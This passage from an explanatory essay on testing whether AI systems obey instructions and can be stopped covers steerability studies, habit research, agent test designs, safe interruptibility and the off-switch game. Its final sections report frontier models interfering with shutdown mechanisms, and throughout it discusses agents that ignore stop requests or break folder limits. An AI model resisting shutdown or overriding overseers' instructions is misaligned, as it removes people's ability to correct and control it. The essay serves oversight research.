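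"Unreachable" needs similar caution, because with *p* at 0.05, an output that appears in 1 conversation out of 25 can still be called unreachable. An overseer worried about a rare and harmful output would need a much smaller *p*. At *p* = 0.001, the sentence-length test requires 5,296 conversations per starting point. (Cheng and colleagues give an example at that level, with toxicity scores in eight bins, and list 2,204 samples, but their formula gives 5,073. The smaller figure seems to come from using a base-10 logarithm in only half of the fraction.) Even then, the result would cover only the tester's mix of requests, and somebody running a search like Bhargava's could find a prompt outside that mix that produces the output.

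### Asking small models for a degree of formality

In their main experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters for a story with a given formality, from 0 to 100%. A separate neural network scored each reply. If the score didn't match the request, the model received an automatic message with the requested and actual scores, which also stated whether the reply was too formal or too informal. Each conversation ran for up to five turns, and the reachable sets allowed an error of 10 percentage points.

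Without examples in the prompt, none of the models was fully controllable by the fifth turn, and all three leaned towards formal writing. When the prompt included five examples with their scores, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable by turn five, but SmolLM3-3B did not. For Qwen and Gemma, five examples and a single turn worked better than five turns of feedback without examples. The opposite was true for SmolLM3, so an overseer can't assume that a prompting method that works on one model will work on another.

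Feedback didn't reliably bring the models closer to the target, and they often overshot it. In one conversation, the user wanted a formality score of 96.31%, and Qwen3-4B's first reply scored 99.72%. When the user said this was too formal, the model wrote "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", then replaced "at once" with "immediately", then with "without delay", and finally went back to "at once". The scores barely moved. All the replies were within the 10-point tolerance, so they would count as hits in the reachability test.

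None of the attempts worked well as a story either. Qwen's first was closer to very formal instructions for writing one. The readout measured only formality, so the test couldn't detect that the model hadn't followed the rest of the request.

In a test of Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, without examples, the controllable set kept growing with model size. Accuracy improved most among the smallest models and then levelled off. The 14-billion-parameter model missed the requested formality by about 25 points on average, compared with 33 for random guessing. With five examples and five turns, the smaller Qwen3-4B had a typical error of 9 points. The paper gives the length of the conversations without examples as five turns in one place and one turn in another.

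Success on one task was a poor guide to success on another. Gemma3-4B did well on formality but wasn't fully controllable when simply asked for an odd or even number, a task Qwen3-4B managed perfectly. SmolLM3 was usually right on that task but still failed the controllability test because its accuracy depended on how the conversation had opened, which an average score would not show.

Formality may be hard to control because it is a matter of degree. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on targets ranging from a broad aim, such as expressing autonomy, to an exact detail, such as including the word "self-authored". On the model it analyses most closely, prompting scored around 3 out of 4 at every level of detail. A model can follow a precise instruction about a word more easily than it can write text that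 is 76% formal.

### Reaching an output and getting it on request

In a lift with wrongly wired buttons, pressing 3 might take you to the seventh floor. You can still get from any floor to any other, so the whole building is in the controllable set. But the lift is badly calibrated, because what you get doesn't match what you asked for. If the wiring stays the same, a patient visitor can learn which button goes where.

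Cheng and colleagues found a similar gap in image generators. They asked for images with a given colour saturation, from 0 to 100%. Two of the models, FLUX-s and SDXL, produced images across the whole range, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. The researchers write in the main text that saturation is not controllable, but in the appendix they call these two models "theoretically controllable". The appendix is right that the models can reach the values, but users still can't reliably get a particular one by asking for it.

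The image models also made more ordinary errors, in number and position. FLUX-s was the best at drawing a requested number of objects, from 0 to 20. It drew more objects when asked for more, but was typically off by about 3.5. When asked for an object in a particular corner, the models tended to put it in the centre.

Randomness can widen the gap. Suppose a language model ignores the user and picks a sentence length from 1 to 10 at random. Each length turns up in about 10% of conversations from every starting point, so the sampling procedure would put all ten in the controllable set. But on Moors's definition the user controls nothing, because the user's wanting a particular length never causes it. Cheng and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by having the language models always choose the most probable token, so that the same input gives the same reply. Anyone who tests a model with its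 usual randomness on also has to measure calibration.

A user may also be unable to find the request that would work. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) asked people to get a model to reproduce outputs it had already generated. People did poorly with all of the image and language models tested.

A reply can also make the requested change while changing something else. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, asked models to rewrite texts and scored the results for reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, each on a scale from 0 to 1. They divided the error into two parts. Miscalibration is the shortfall or overshoot in the requested direction, as a share of the change requested. Side effects are the unrequested change, as a share of all the change that occurred.

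Suppose a user asks a model to make a text 0.4 harder to read and no more formal. The model makes it 0.3 harder and 0.4 more formal. Miscalibration is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. The total change is √(0.3² + 0.4²), or 0.5, so side effects are 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. This result would look fairly good on a test that measured only reading difficulty.

Larger models were better calibrated. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Side effects hardly improved, and even the best model on that measure, Llama-3.3-70B, had a median of 0.718. It tended to make texts more formal when the user wanted them harder to read, and it did worse when the user wanted them harder to read but less formal. More detailed prompts didn't solve the problem.

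The models could produce better rewrites, though. When Chang and colleagues took the best of four attempts by the small Llama model, the median error was lower than GPT-4.1's on a single attempt. Good outputs were rare, so a user who can score several drafts automatically can get more control over the same model by picking the best one. This works less well for an agent, because its first attempt may already have changed something in the world.

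### Testing an agent at work

GenCtrl's guarantees hold only for the inputs, readout and starting points in the test. A tester who rewrites the feedback message or changes the mix of starting points has to run the test again. The tasks are also much simpler than real work, and The Decoder's *Apple study reveals AI controllability is fragile and varies wildly* points out that the study left out the frontier models many people use every day. The study's scores are therefore weak evidence of how controllable a current coding agent is, although a tester could apply the method to one.

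The starting points would have to change first. Cheng and colleagues used conversation openings unrelated to the task, but an agent halfway through a job has open files, test results and a long record of its own actions. Menon and colleagues found that such a record can keep a model on the wrong goal. A tester would need to save many real jobs at different stages and restore the saved job, including its files, before each run. For the input, the tester could use the design in *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026), which inserts one message into the agent's context at a chosen step and then lets the agent carry on. It tries each way of writing the message at the same steps of the same jobs, which makes the comparison fair.

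The readout would have to cover the rest of the job. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent chooses correctly between using a tool, asking for missing information and declining, and then whether it succeeds in the follow-up. On Qwen3-8B, a method that edits the model's internal activity scored slightly better than prompting on the first decision (42% against 40.5%) but worse on the follow-up (16.25% against 24.5%). Anyone who looked only at the first decision would have picked the method that did worse on the follow-up. For the user who wants an agent to leave the billing folder alone, the readout should record whether the agent touched the folder at any later step and whether it still finished the permitted work.

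The test should also account for the skill of whoever writes the instructions. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) had one language model watch another and step in when it seemed to be going wrong. Across seven sets of questions, an untrained supervisor improved the results by 1.84 points. After reinforcement learning, the supervisor improved them by 6.66 points while intervening less than once per task. With a team of agents, the untrained supervisor made the results worse. A test that uses expertly written instructions will therefore overstate how much control an ordinary overseer has.

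Finally, reachability is too weak a standard for an instruction that protects something. At *p* = 0.05, "leaves the folder alone" would count as reachable even if the agent obeyed only 1 time in 20. The overseer needs to know how often the agent disobeys. If it obeys in 100 out of 100 independent runs, the overseer can be 95% confident that it disobeys less than about 3% of the time in jobs like those tested. Getting that figure below 1% takes 299 runs without a failure. The runs would have to include instructions that go against the agent's training, where failures are more likely.

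## Testing whether an instruction beats a trained response

An instruction conflicts with a system's training when it requires one response to a cue but training has made a different response the strongest. Psychologists call the strongest response prepotent, and they have been giving people instructions that conflict with prepotent responses since the 1930s. Their experimental designs transfer fairly easily to language models, because a tester can write both the instruction and the familiar cue as text.

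### Naming the ink

The best-known design is J. R. Stroop's, from 1935. *Half a Century of Research on the Stroop Effect* (MacLeod, 1991) describes how 100 people had to name the ink colours of 100 words as fast as they could. Each word named a different colour from its ink, such as "red" printed in blue. The task took them 110.3 seconds on average, compared with 63.3 seconds for plain coloured squares. They knew what to do and could do it, but their habit of reading slowed them by 47 seconds. Conflicting ink hardly slowed a separate group of 70 people who read the words aloud (43.3 seconds, compared with 41.0 for black ink).

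Practice can change this imbalance. After another 32 people spent eight days naming ink colours, the ink did interfere with their reading. They took 34.8 seconds to read a card of 50 words, up from 19.4 before the practice. On a second test they took 22.0 seconds, so the effect had mostly gone.

Stroop's participants could slow down to avoid mistakes, but those in Shiffrin and Schneider's letter-search experiment couldn't, because each display lasted a fifth of a second. After the experimenters swapped the practised targets and distractors, participants reported trying various methods and going back to rehearsing the targets deliberately, as they had when they were beginners. The new instruction had changed what they were trying to do, but their deliberate search now worked worse than a beginner's, apparently because their trained response still drew their attention to the old targets.

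### Driving home without the fish

The same conflict happens outside the laboratory. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, examined roughly 1,000 slips, or unintended actions. In what he called a capture error, a familiar sequence of actions replaces a similar, less familiar one that the person intended. His example is planning to stop at the fish store while driving home from the university. The route to the store is almost identical to the route home, so he drives straight home unless the plan is active when he reaches the turning.

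*From little slips to big disasters* (2017), a blog's reposting of work by the psychologist James Reason, puts such intrusions of strong habits at about 40% of all absent-minded slips, the largest category. The intruding activity tended to be recent and frequent, and to share places, movements and objects with the intended one. In *A diary study of action slips in healthy individuals*, which repeated Reason's method, 189 volunteers recorded an average of 6.4 slips of all kinds in a week. None of these figures is a failure rate, because a diary records the evening when someone drove past the fish store but not the evenings when they remembered to stop.

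Reason's chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* adds that train drivers occasionally see a red signal as green because they are used to a green one at that point. In British studies of trains that ran past red signals, a few signals accounted for a very large proportion of the cases. That suggests the main problem was badly placed signals rather than careless drivers.

Norman also describes mode errors, in which someone misjudges the situation and does what would have been right in a different one. In one experimental text editor, a writer who tried to insert the word "edit" while the program was in command mode would destroy the whole manuscript and be unable to undo the damage. The error came from misjudging the program's mode, not from a habit overriding the writer's intention. When an agent breaks an instruction, an overseer has to consider both whether a trained response overrode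 the instruction and whether the agent misjudged the situation.

### Cutting the time to prepare

In their five experiments, de Wit and colleagues found no sign that longer training gave people stronger habits. Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019), in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, suspected that people had formed habits but had time to replace the habitual response before acting. They had 22 people learn which of four keys to press for each of four unfamiliar symbols, and practise for 4,000 trials over four days. Then they swapped the keys for two of the symbols. With no time limit, participants learned the new rule in about 40 trials, much the same as after minimal practice, so by that measure they had formed no habit.

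The experimenters then controlled how long participants had to respond. Participants heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the fourth. The symbol appeared between 0 and 1.2 seconds before that tone. With less than about 0.3 seconds, people were guessing. With 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, they often pressed the old key, and with more time they mostly pressed the new one. When people had practised the old keys only minimally, there was no such period in which the old key dominated.

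Hardwick and colleagues explain this as a race. The old response becomes ready at time *T<sub>A</sub>* after the symbol appears and the new one at a later time, *T<sub>B</sub>*. Both times vary from trial to trial around averages μ<sub>*A*</sub> and μ<sub>*B*</sub>, with spreads σ<sub>*A*</sub> and σ<sub>*B*</sub>. Once the new response is ready it replaces the old one, and the person makes whichever is ready when they have to move. Leaving out guesses and lapses, the chance of the old response at time *t* is

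*P*(*T<sub>A</sub>* < *t* < *T<sub>B</sub>*) = Φ((*t* − μ<sub>*A*</sub>)/σ<sub>*A*</sub>) × [1 − Φ((*t* − μ<sub>*B*</sub>)/σ<sub>*B*</sub>)],

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*.

Suppose the old response is ready after 400 milliseconds on average, with a spread of 50, and the new one after 550, with a spread of 100. Someone who has to move at 450 milliseconds makes the old response 71% of the time, and someone who can wait until 650 makes it 16% of the time. Now suppose more practice cuts the old response's average to 350 milliseconds. The chance of making it at 400 milliseconds rises from 47% to 79%, even though the new response is ready as soon as before and the habit is therefore no harder to replace.

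Hardwick and colleagues found roughly this in 14 people who practised for 20,000 trials. Under time pressure, these participants made more old responses than the four-day group, and the model predicted the increase well when only the speed of the old response was changed. Without a time limit, they needed 76 trials to learn the new rule, probably because they kept answering at the speed that had worked during practice.

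A trained response can also interfere without causing a wrong answer. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe an experiment in which heavily trained people followed a changed rule correctly but took longer than people with little training.

More time to respond helps people follow some kinds of instruction more than others. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) gave two groups the same 1,440 training trials over six days. One group then had to swap some responses. The other had to withhold responses whose outcome had lost its value, which is closer to obeying a request to stop. On a score where 0 means perfect adjustment and 1 means none, the swapping group improved from 0.50 with the least time to respond to 0.10 with the most. The withholding group improved only from 0.38 to 0.32.

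The raw counts for the withholding group were misleading. With very little time, people failed to press on 21.5% of the trials where pressing still earned something, so part of their apparent restraint when the outcome was worthless was a failure to respond at all. This made the habit seem to grow with thought, since people pressed for the worthless outcome slightly more often when they had more time. Their memory of which cue led to which outcome had also slipped during training, from 93% correct to 79%, and those who remembered less tended to make more errors.

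### Stroop for language models

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open-weight language models text versions of 13 psychological tasks. In its Stroop task, the model sees a word with a written colour label and has to name the label and ignore the word. The human figures come from a published study of people who did the ordinary version.

| | Correct when word and colour match | Correct when they conflict | Answers with the word itself when they conflict |
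|---|---|---|---|
| 54 language models | 92.6% | 55.5% | 37.6% |
| People | 97.6% | 92.5% | 4.2% |

The models got 44.5% of the conflicting items wrong, and in more than four-fifths of those errors they gave the word they should have ignored. General confusion would not produce errors this one-sided. All 23 model families made more of these errors than people did.

Larger models did better, but the evidence for this is weak. Across all 54 models, conflict raised the error rate by 32 percentage points more than it did in people. For the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the difference was about 4 points, with a plausible range from 3 points below the human figure to 14 above it. Only three of those nine had a larger increase than people did. Hou and colleagues found no reliable relation between model size and interference across the 54 models.

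The comparison with people is also incomplete, because no people took the text version and the models were under no time pressure. The conflict mostly slows people down, but a model that must answer immediately cannot slow down, so this test can detect the conflict only through errors. The panel also included no closed models and only three that reason before answering, so it is weak evidence about the systems that most companies now use.

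A model can get every matching item right just by reading the words, so a high score on those items doesn't show that it understood the instruction. The flanker task in the same battery shows how a lack of understanding can hide the effect of conflict. The model has to identify the middle symbol in a row, and only 18 of the 54 models reliably beat chance even when all the symbols were the same. Across all 54, conflict seemed to hurt models about as much as people, because the models that couldn't do the task were close to guessing with or without a conflict. Among the 18 that could, conflict raised the error rate by 32 points more than it did in people.

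### Redefining a familiar word

Reading a word is a single trained response, and a tester may want to know whether stronger responses are harder to override. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, measured this by giving familiar words temporary meanings. One prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" in a glossary, then asks for a word related to "doctor" using only that glossary. The right answer is "forest", and the familiar distractor is "hospital". A neutral version redefines a word with weaker associations, such as "class", as "forest". The two possible answers stay the same, so any difference in results comes from which word is redefined.

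Wang scores each prompt by the model's preference for the right answer,

*S* = log *P*(forest) − log *P*(hospital),

and measures interference as *S* in the neutral version minus *S* in the conflicting one. For one small model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, *S* was 16.78 with "class" and 8.03 with "doctor", so the interference was 8.75. The model still considered "forest" about 3,000 times as likely as "hospital" in the conflicting version, and a test that only counted right answers would have found nothing. In the neutral version the ratio was about 19 million. Like the slower but correct answers of trained people, this is a cost that accuracy doesn't show.

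Average interference was positive in all 11 models tested, which had between 1 and 9 billion parameters. To measure the strength of the usual meaning, Wang asked each model for a word related to "doctor" without a glossary and compared the probabilities of the same two answers. A stronger preference for the familiar answer predicted more interference. After allowing for word frequency, model size and other factors, each extra unit of preference (in natural logarithms) went with 0.114 units more interference. This slope is modest, since even a very large gap of 10 units in preference would cut the odds of the right answer to about a third.

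The relation held when the new meaning was arbitrary, another sense of the word, or taken from a technical field. It did not hold when the prompt defined a word as its opposite, such as "small" meaning "big". Antonyms also produced the least interference on average, even though they contradict the usual meaning most directly. However, those prompts asked for a synonym instead of a related word, and the different wording may have contributed.

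Wang also copied internal activity from the neutral version into the antonym prompts in five of the smaller models. Copying it at the redefined word, its new meaning and the later question restored nearly all of the lost preference for the right answer. When the activity for the new meaning came from an unrelated item, the familiar answer still became less likely, but the likelihood of the right answer fell even more. Weakening the trained response is therefore not enough if the model doesn't also retain what the instruction asked for.

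### Familiar phrases and familiar problems

Reason's chapter describes a children's game in which the answers to a series of questions are "oak", "croak", "joke", "cloak" and "smoke". The next question is what you call the white of an egg, and most people say "yolk". They know what "white" means, but the rhyme and the link with eggs make the wrong word hard to resist.

Language models can similarly repeat a well-known phrase when told to change it. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest launched in 2022, collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. In one of them, the memo trap, the model had to write a phrase that began like a famous quotation but ended with a different, specified word. For "Absence makes the heart grow", the instruction might demand "heavy" instead of "fonder". McKenzie and colleagues (2023) reported in *Inverse Scaling* that larger models gave the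 familiar ending more often. Those models are now several generations old, but the result is still a useful warning that added size can strengthen a memorised response as well as the ability to follow instructions. Which gains more may depend on the task.

A whole method of solution can also be prepotent. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang and colleagues (2025) altered well-known puzzles and competition mathematics problems so that the usual approach no longer worked. Reasoning models often used it anyway. Some noticed the altered condition but decided it must be a mistake in the question. These models would still pass a simple check of whether they had read the instruction.

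### When two instructions compete

Models must also be trained to handle conflicting instructions from different people. Developers generally intend the operator's system prompt to outrank the user's message. *Control Illusion* (Geng et al., 2025) tested six models with conflicting instructions about simple matters such as format, and found that they did not reliably follow this ranking. The models tended strongly to follow certain constraints, whichever instruction ranked higher.

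A test of priority must have the operator make each demand in some trials and the user make it in others. Suppose a model obeys the operator 95% of the time when the operator wants lowercase and the user wants capitals, but only 20% of the time when they swap demands. This model mostly writes in lowercase, whoever asks for it, but its average obedience of 57.5% would look like a weak preference for the operator.

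Before a release, a developer might find that an agent told to work in one project sometimes changes files in another. A trained response may have beaten the instruction, but the agent may instead have misread where the boundary lies or given finishing the task more weight than the limit. The developer has reason to delay the release in any of these cases, but would need a controlled comparison to know what to fix.

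### Whether reasoning works like preparation time

If people need time to replace a prepared response, a model might need to reason before it answers. In another *CogBattery* task, the model has to say whether each letter matches the one two places earlier. Only three of the 54 models reached 80% accuracy, averaged over matching and non-matching letters, and they were the three that reason first. This is weak evidence, because those three may also differ from the others in other ways. The goal-reversal test by Menon and colleagues is better evidence, because it compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with itself. Reasoning helped the model switch to the new goal.

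People and models differ in what happens to the old response. In Hardwick's race, the new response completely replaces the old one before the person moves. When a model writes down the familiar approach, those words stay in its context and influence everything that follows. Reasoning can also begin with a trained response, as Van Deventer and colleagues found with the word "Okay", and the models in Jang's study that stuck to the familiar approach had plenty of room to reason. More reasoning gives a model more chances both to apply the instruction and to abandon it.

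A tester can compare the strength of the two effects by giving a model the same items with no reasoning, a short reasoning allowance and a long one. If reasoning works like preparation time, trained responses should become rarer as the allowance grows, mainly on the conflicting items. If they become more common, the reasoning is bringing back the familiar approach. The tester must count unfinished answers separately, because a model that uses up its allowance may give no response, like the people who failed to press in time.

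### A test with folder names

For a coding agent, the prepotent response might be to treat a folder called "tmp" as disposable. The tester builds a small project in a copy that nobody needs, asks the agent to free some disk space, and includes one instruction stating which folder holds permanent records and which holds files it may delete. Only the names change:

| Type of item | Permanent records are in | Disposable files are in | How the agent can get it right |
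|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | records | tmp | By following the instruction or just the names |
| Neutral | blue | green | By following the instruction |
| Conflicting | tmp | records | By following the instruction against the names |

Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, likewise had 60 people perform actions that either matched or conflicted with a trained sequence. The neutral row matters most for the agent, because it shows whether the agent can apply the instruction when the names don't help. The tester should also ask a separate copy which folder must be kept. If that copy answers wrongly, or the agent often fails on neutral items, the tester needs to rewrite the instruction before the conflicting items can reveal anything. Rafei and colleagues similarly let people start the timed swapping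 test only after they got more than 80% right on the new rule without time pressure.

Suppose the agent deletes the right folder in 98 of 100 neutral runs and 80 of 100 conflicting ones. The names have then lowered its success rate by 18 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 8 points either way. If it deletes the right folder in 80 runs of each kind, the conflict has made no measurable difference, and the problem is the instruction or the agent's general ability.

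To measure how strongly each folder name prompts deletion, the tester first leaves out the instruction and counts how often the agent deletes a folder with that name. It might delete "tmp" in 98 runs out of 100, "old" in 80 and "misc" in 55. The tester then restores the instruction and gives each name in turn to the folder of permanent records, always keeping the disposable files in "green". If the agent wrongly deletes "tmp" most often and "misc" least, the strength of the trained response probably affects how well the instruction works. The tester can repeat the set with the instruction placed many steps before the deletion, which makes the test more like the case of Norman's driver, who already knew about the fish when he set out.

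An overseer who finds this pattern can rename the folder to remove the cue, and may not have to change the agent. A railway can likewise move a signal that drivers keep misreading. Renaming the folder won't help if the agent meets the same cue in projects the overseer doesn't control.

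## Stopping a system that is already acting

Once an agent has begun deleting a folder, the user can send a stop request, which the agent may ignore, or use an enforced halt, which cuts off the agent's computing or its access to the files. The two methods fail for different reasons, so an overseer learns little about one by testing the other.

### What each kind of stop needs

A stop request has to arrive in time. Many agents read new messages only between steps, so an agent may not see a request typed during a ten-minute command until the command has finished. The agent then has to recognise the message as an order to stop, accept that the sender is entitled to give it, and put it ahead of finishing the job. If all this goes well, the agent can leave things tidier by undoing a half-made change and reporting how far it got.

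An enforced halt needs no cooperation from the agent, but engineers have to prepare for it. They have to put the switch where the agent can't alter it, and the switch has to cover whatever the agent has started. An agent may have launched other programs, scheduled a job for midnight or passed work to a second agent, and these can carry on after its own process ends. Withdrawing the agent's passwords and access keys limits what they can do. Engineers also have to plan for the state a sudden halt leaves behind. If an agent is moving customer records between two databases, stopping it halfway may leave some customers in both and others in neither.

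Users can't tell from a button's label which kind of stop it provides. A "stop" button in a chat window may end the model's writing at once while a command the model has already issued keeps running on another computer.

### The race to stop a movement

Psychologists use the stop-signal task to measure how well people can stop an action. A participant presses one key for an X and another for an O, as fast as possible. On a minority of trials, a tone sounds shortly after the letter appears, and the participant should then not press either key. People usually hold back if the tone comes early, and usually press anyway if it comes late.

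In 1984, Gordon Logan and William Cowan explained this as a race between a going process, started by the letter, and a stopping process, started by the tone. If the going process finishes first, the person presses. Someone who fails to stop may therefore have noticed the tone, wanted to obey it and begun stopping at the usual speed, but too late.

Nobody can time a successful stop directly, because nothing happens at the end of it. Logan and Cowan's model gets round this by using the trials without a tone. Let *d* be the delay before the tone, *S* the time that stopping takes, and *F*(*t*) the share of ordinary responses that finish within *t* of the letter. The stopping process finishes at *d* + *S*, so every response that would have finished sooner escapes:

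*P*(escape) = *F*(*d* + *S*).

Suppose half of the responses escape when the tone comes after 250 milliseconds. Stopping must then finish at the median response time, when half of ordinary responses are complete. If the median is 450 milliseconds, stopping takes about 200 milliseconds (450 − 250). The model can then predict what happens at other delays. If the tone comes after 350 milliseconds, stopping finishes at about 550, and if 85% of ordinary responses are faster than that, about 85% should escape.

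This calculation assumes that *S* is constant and that the tone doesn't change the going process. Participants can make it inaccurate by waiting to see whether a tone will come. If someone slows down until their median response takes 550 milliseconds, they will stop successfully far more often at the same delay, although their stopping process is no faster. An overseer who only counts successful stops could similarly mistake an agent's slowness for responsiveness to stop requests, since a slow agent is easier to stop in time than a fast one that responds to requests in the same way.

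### Points of no return

An agent's action also has a point after which stopping it is useless. Suppose an agent is sending 10,000 emails at 50 a second. The user presses the stop switch after 20 seconds, and the agent halts 30 seconds later. By then 2,500 emails have gone out, and the switch prevents the other 7,500. If the agent had instead handed the whole list to a mailing service with a single two-second command, the switch would have prevented none. Engineers can move this point later by having the mailing service hold every message for five minutes, which gives the user time to cancel all 10,000.

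The race model describes this enforced halt quite well, because the switch and the emails run separately and one of them finishes first. It describes a stop request less well, because an agent may have no stopping process for the request to start. In people, the tone starts such a process, and the main uncertainty is whether it will finish in time. For the agent, the request is just one more piece of context, and sending it earlier won't help if training has given the agent little tendency to comply.

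A tester can tell these failures apart by sending the stop request at different times before an irreversible step. If the agent stops reliably when the request arrives three steps ahead but not when it arrives one step ahead, late requests leave it too little time to stop. If it carries on equally often regardless of timing, the overseer needs to change the agent or rely on a halt.

### Learning from interruptions

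Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 radio talk that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. A machine that learns from reward might learn to avoid those moments. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates this with a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching matters more, so it earns a reward of 1, while sorting earns 0.6. But it rains half the time, and whenever it rains the operator has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing for the trip. Fetching then earns only 0.5 on average, which gives the robot a reason to stay indoors. In trying to protect the robot, the operator has accidentally taught it to neglect the more important job.

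Whether the robot learns this lesson depends on its learning method. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that store a value, *Q*, for each action in each situation. After an action earns reward *r*, both adjust its stored value towards *r* plus a share, γ, of the value of what comes next. They differ in what they count as coming next:

- Q-learning uses the best action available in the new situation, *r* + γ max *Q*(next situation, any action).
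- Sarsa uses the action that the robot really takes there, *r* + γ *Q*(next situation, actual next action).

Suppose stepping outside earns nothing, but the robot can then fetch a box, worth 1, or stand still, worth 0. On half its trips, an interruption forces it to stand still. With γ at 0.9, Q-learning values stepping outside at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, because fetching a box is still the best action available. Sarsa averages over what the robot actually did, which gives 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.45. If staying indoors is worth 0.6, the Q-learning robot keeps going out and the Sarsa robot stays in. Orseau and Armstrong also give a simple repair for Sarsa. When an interruption forces an action on the robot, the update uses an action the robot would have chosen itself.

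Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it tends towards the behaviour that would be best with no further interruptions. They prove that Q-learning has this property under certain conditions. The proof requires that pressing the stop button sometimes has no effect, with the chance that it works approaching certainty only as learning goes on. Otherwise, a robot that was stopped every time it went outside to fetch a box would never learn what fetching one is worth. The proof also assumes that the agent can always get from any situation to any other, which excludes the irreversible accidents that people most want a stop button for. They also prove a weaker version for an idealised agent in a much wider range of environments, but no computer could run that agent.

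Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that adjust the policy directly, instead of storing values, can easily be made safely interruptible. Reinforcement learning on language models mostly uses such methods. Their result also concerns what an agent learns from enforced interruptions, so it doesn't guarantee that a trained model will comply with a request to stop. A safely interruptible robot also doesn't prepare for interruptions. If it were shut down at 2 a.m. every night, an overseer would want it to finish or secure its work beforehand. Orseau and Armstrong think this may require a completely different solution.

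### When it pays to let a human decide

Orseau and Armstrong's robot should learn nothing from the operator's decision to stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes nearly the opposite approach and has the robot treat that decision as information. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for a human, but it is uncertain what that is. When considering an action, it can act immediately without asking the human, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

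Suppose the robot assigns a 0.7 probability to the action being worth +10 to the human and a 0.3 probability to it being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or 1. If the human always judges correctly, she allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0, or 7. The robot therefore gains 6 by leaving the off switch enabled. It would gain nothing from a switch triggered at random, for example by lightning, because the trigger would carry no information about whether the action is good.

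Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e* in either case, waiting is worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 20 × *e* = 7 − 13*e*.

This equals 1 when *e* is 6/13, so the robot does better to bypass a human who is wrong more than about 46% of the time. That limit seems generous, since a coin toss would be wrong 50% of the time, but it depends heavily on how sure the robot is. If the robot puts the probability of a good outcome at 0.99, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so waiting is worse once the human errs more than about 2% of the time. A robot that is completely certain gains nothing from the human's opinion and does worse by waiting for anyone who might make a mistake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes a balance between the robot's uncertainty and the human's rationality.

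People may also make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who allows an action worth *U* with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−*U*/β</sup>), where a larger β means worse judgement. When β is 10, the human wrongly blocks the +10 action 27% of the time but wrongly allows the −20 action only 12% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 4.4, still well above the 1 expected from acting without waiting.

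A robot is sometimes right not to defer. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. The danger for an overseer is a robot that is wrongly confident. It may have misjudged the action, the human's competence or both, and it then ignores the person who could correct it. The off-switch game also assumes that the robot wants what is best for the human, which training can't guarantee. The game is therefore a reason to want uncertain agents, but it isn't evidence that present agents will let people stop them.

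### Experiments on shutdown

A system can't finish a task if somebody turns it off, so any goal that requires it to keep working gives it some reason to avoid shutdown, even if it has no fear of it. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials in which they gave 13 language models a simple task in an environment with a shutdown mechanism. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the mechanism to complete the task. Even with explicit instructions not to interfere, some did so up to 97% of the time.

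That figure is the worst result, and models differed a great deal. Results also depended on how strong and clear the instruction was and where it appeared. Models were less likely to obey it in the system prompt than in the user's message, even though developers intend the system prompt to take priority.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that confusion about priorities explains the behaviour better than a survival drive. DeepMind's interpretability team rebuilt an earlier version of the experiment, by Palisade Research, and ran it on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that requesting the next problem would shut the machine down. The team counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem, so even a harmless detour counted as a failure.

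Gemini complied with shutdown in 7% of 1,000 runs when it had no advance instruction about it. With an advance instruction to allow shutdown, it complied in 84%. With the further instruction that this took priority over all others, it complied in all 1,000. It still complied every time when the team said a newer model would replace it. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs with the same clear instructions. All three models also complied every time when the shutdown came after they had submitted their answers and could no longer keep them from completing the task.

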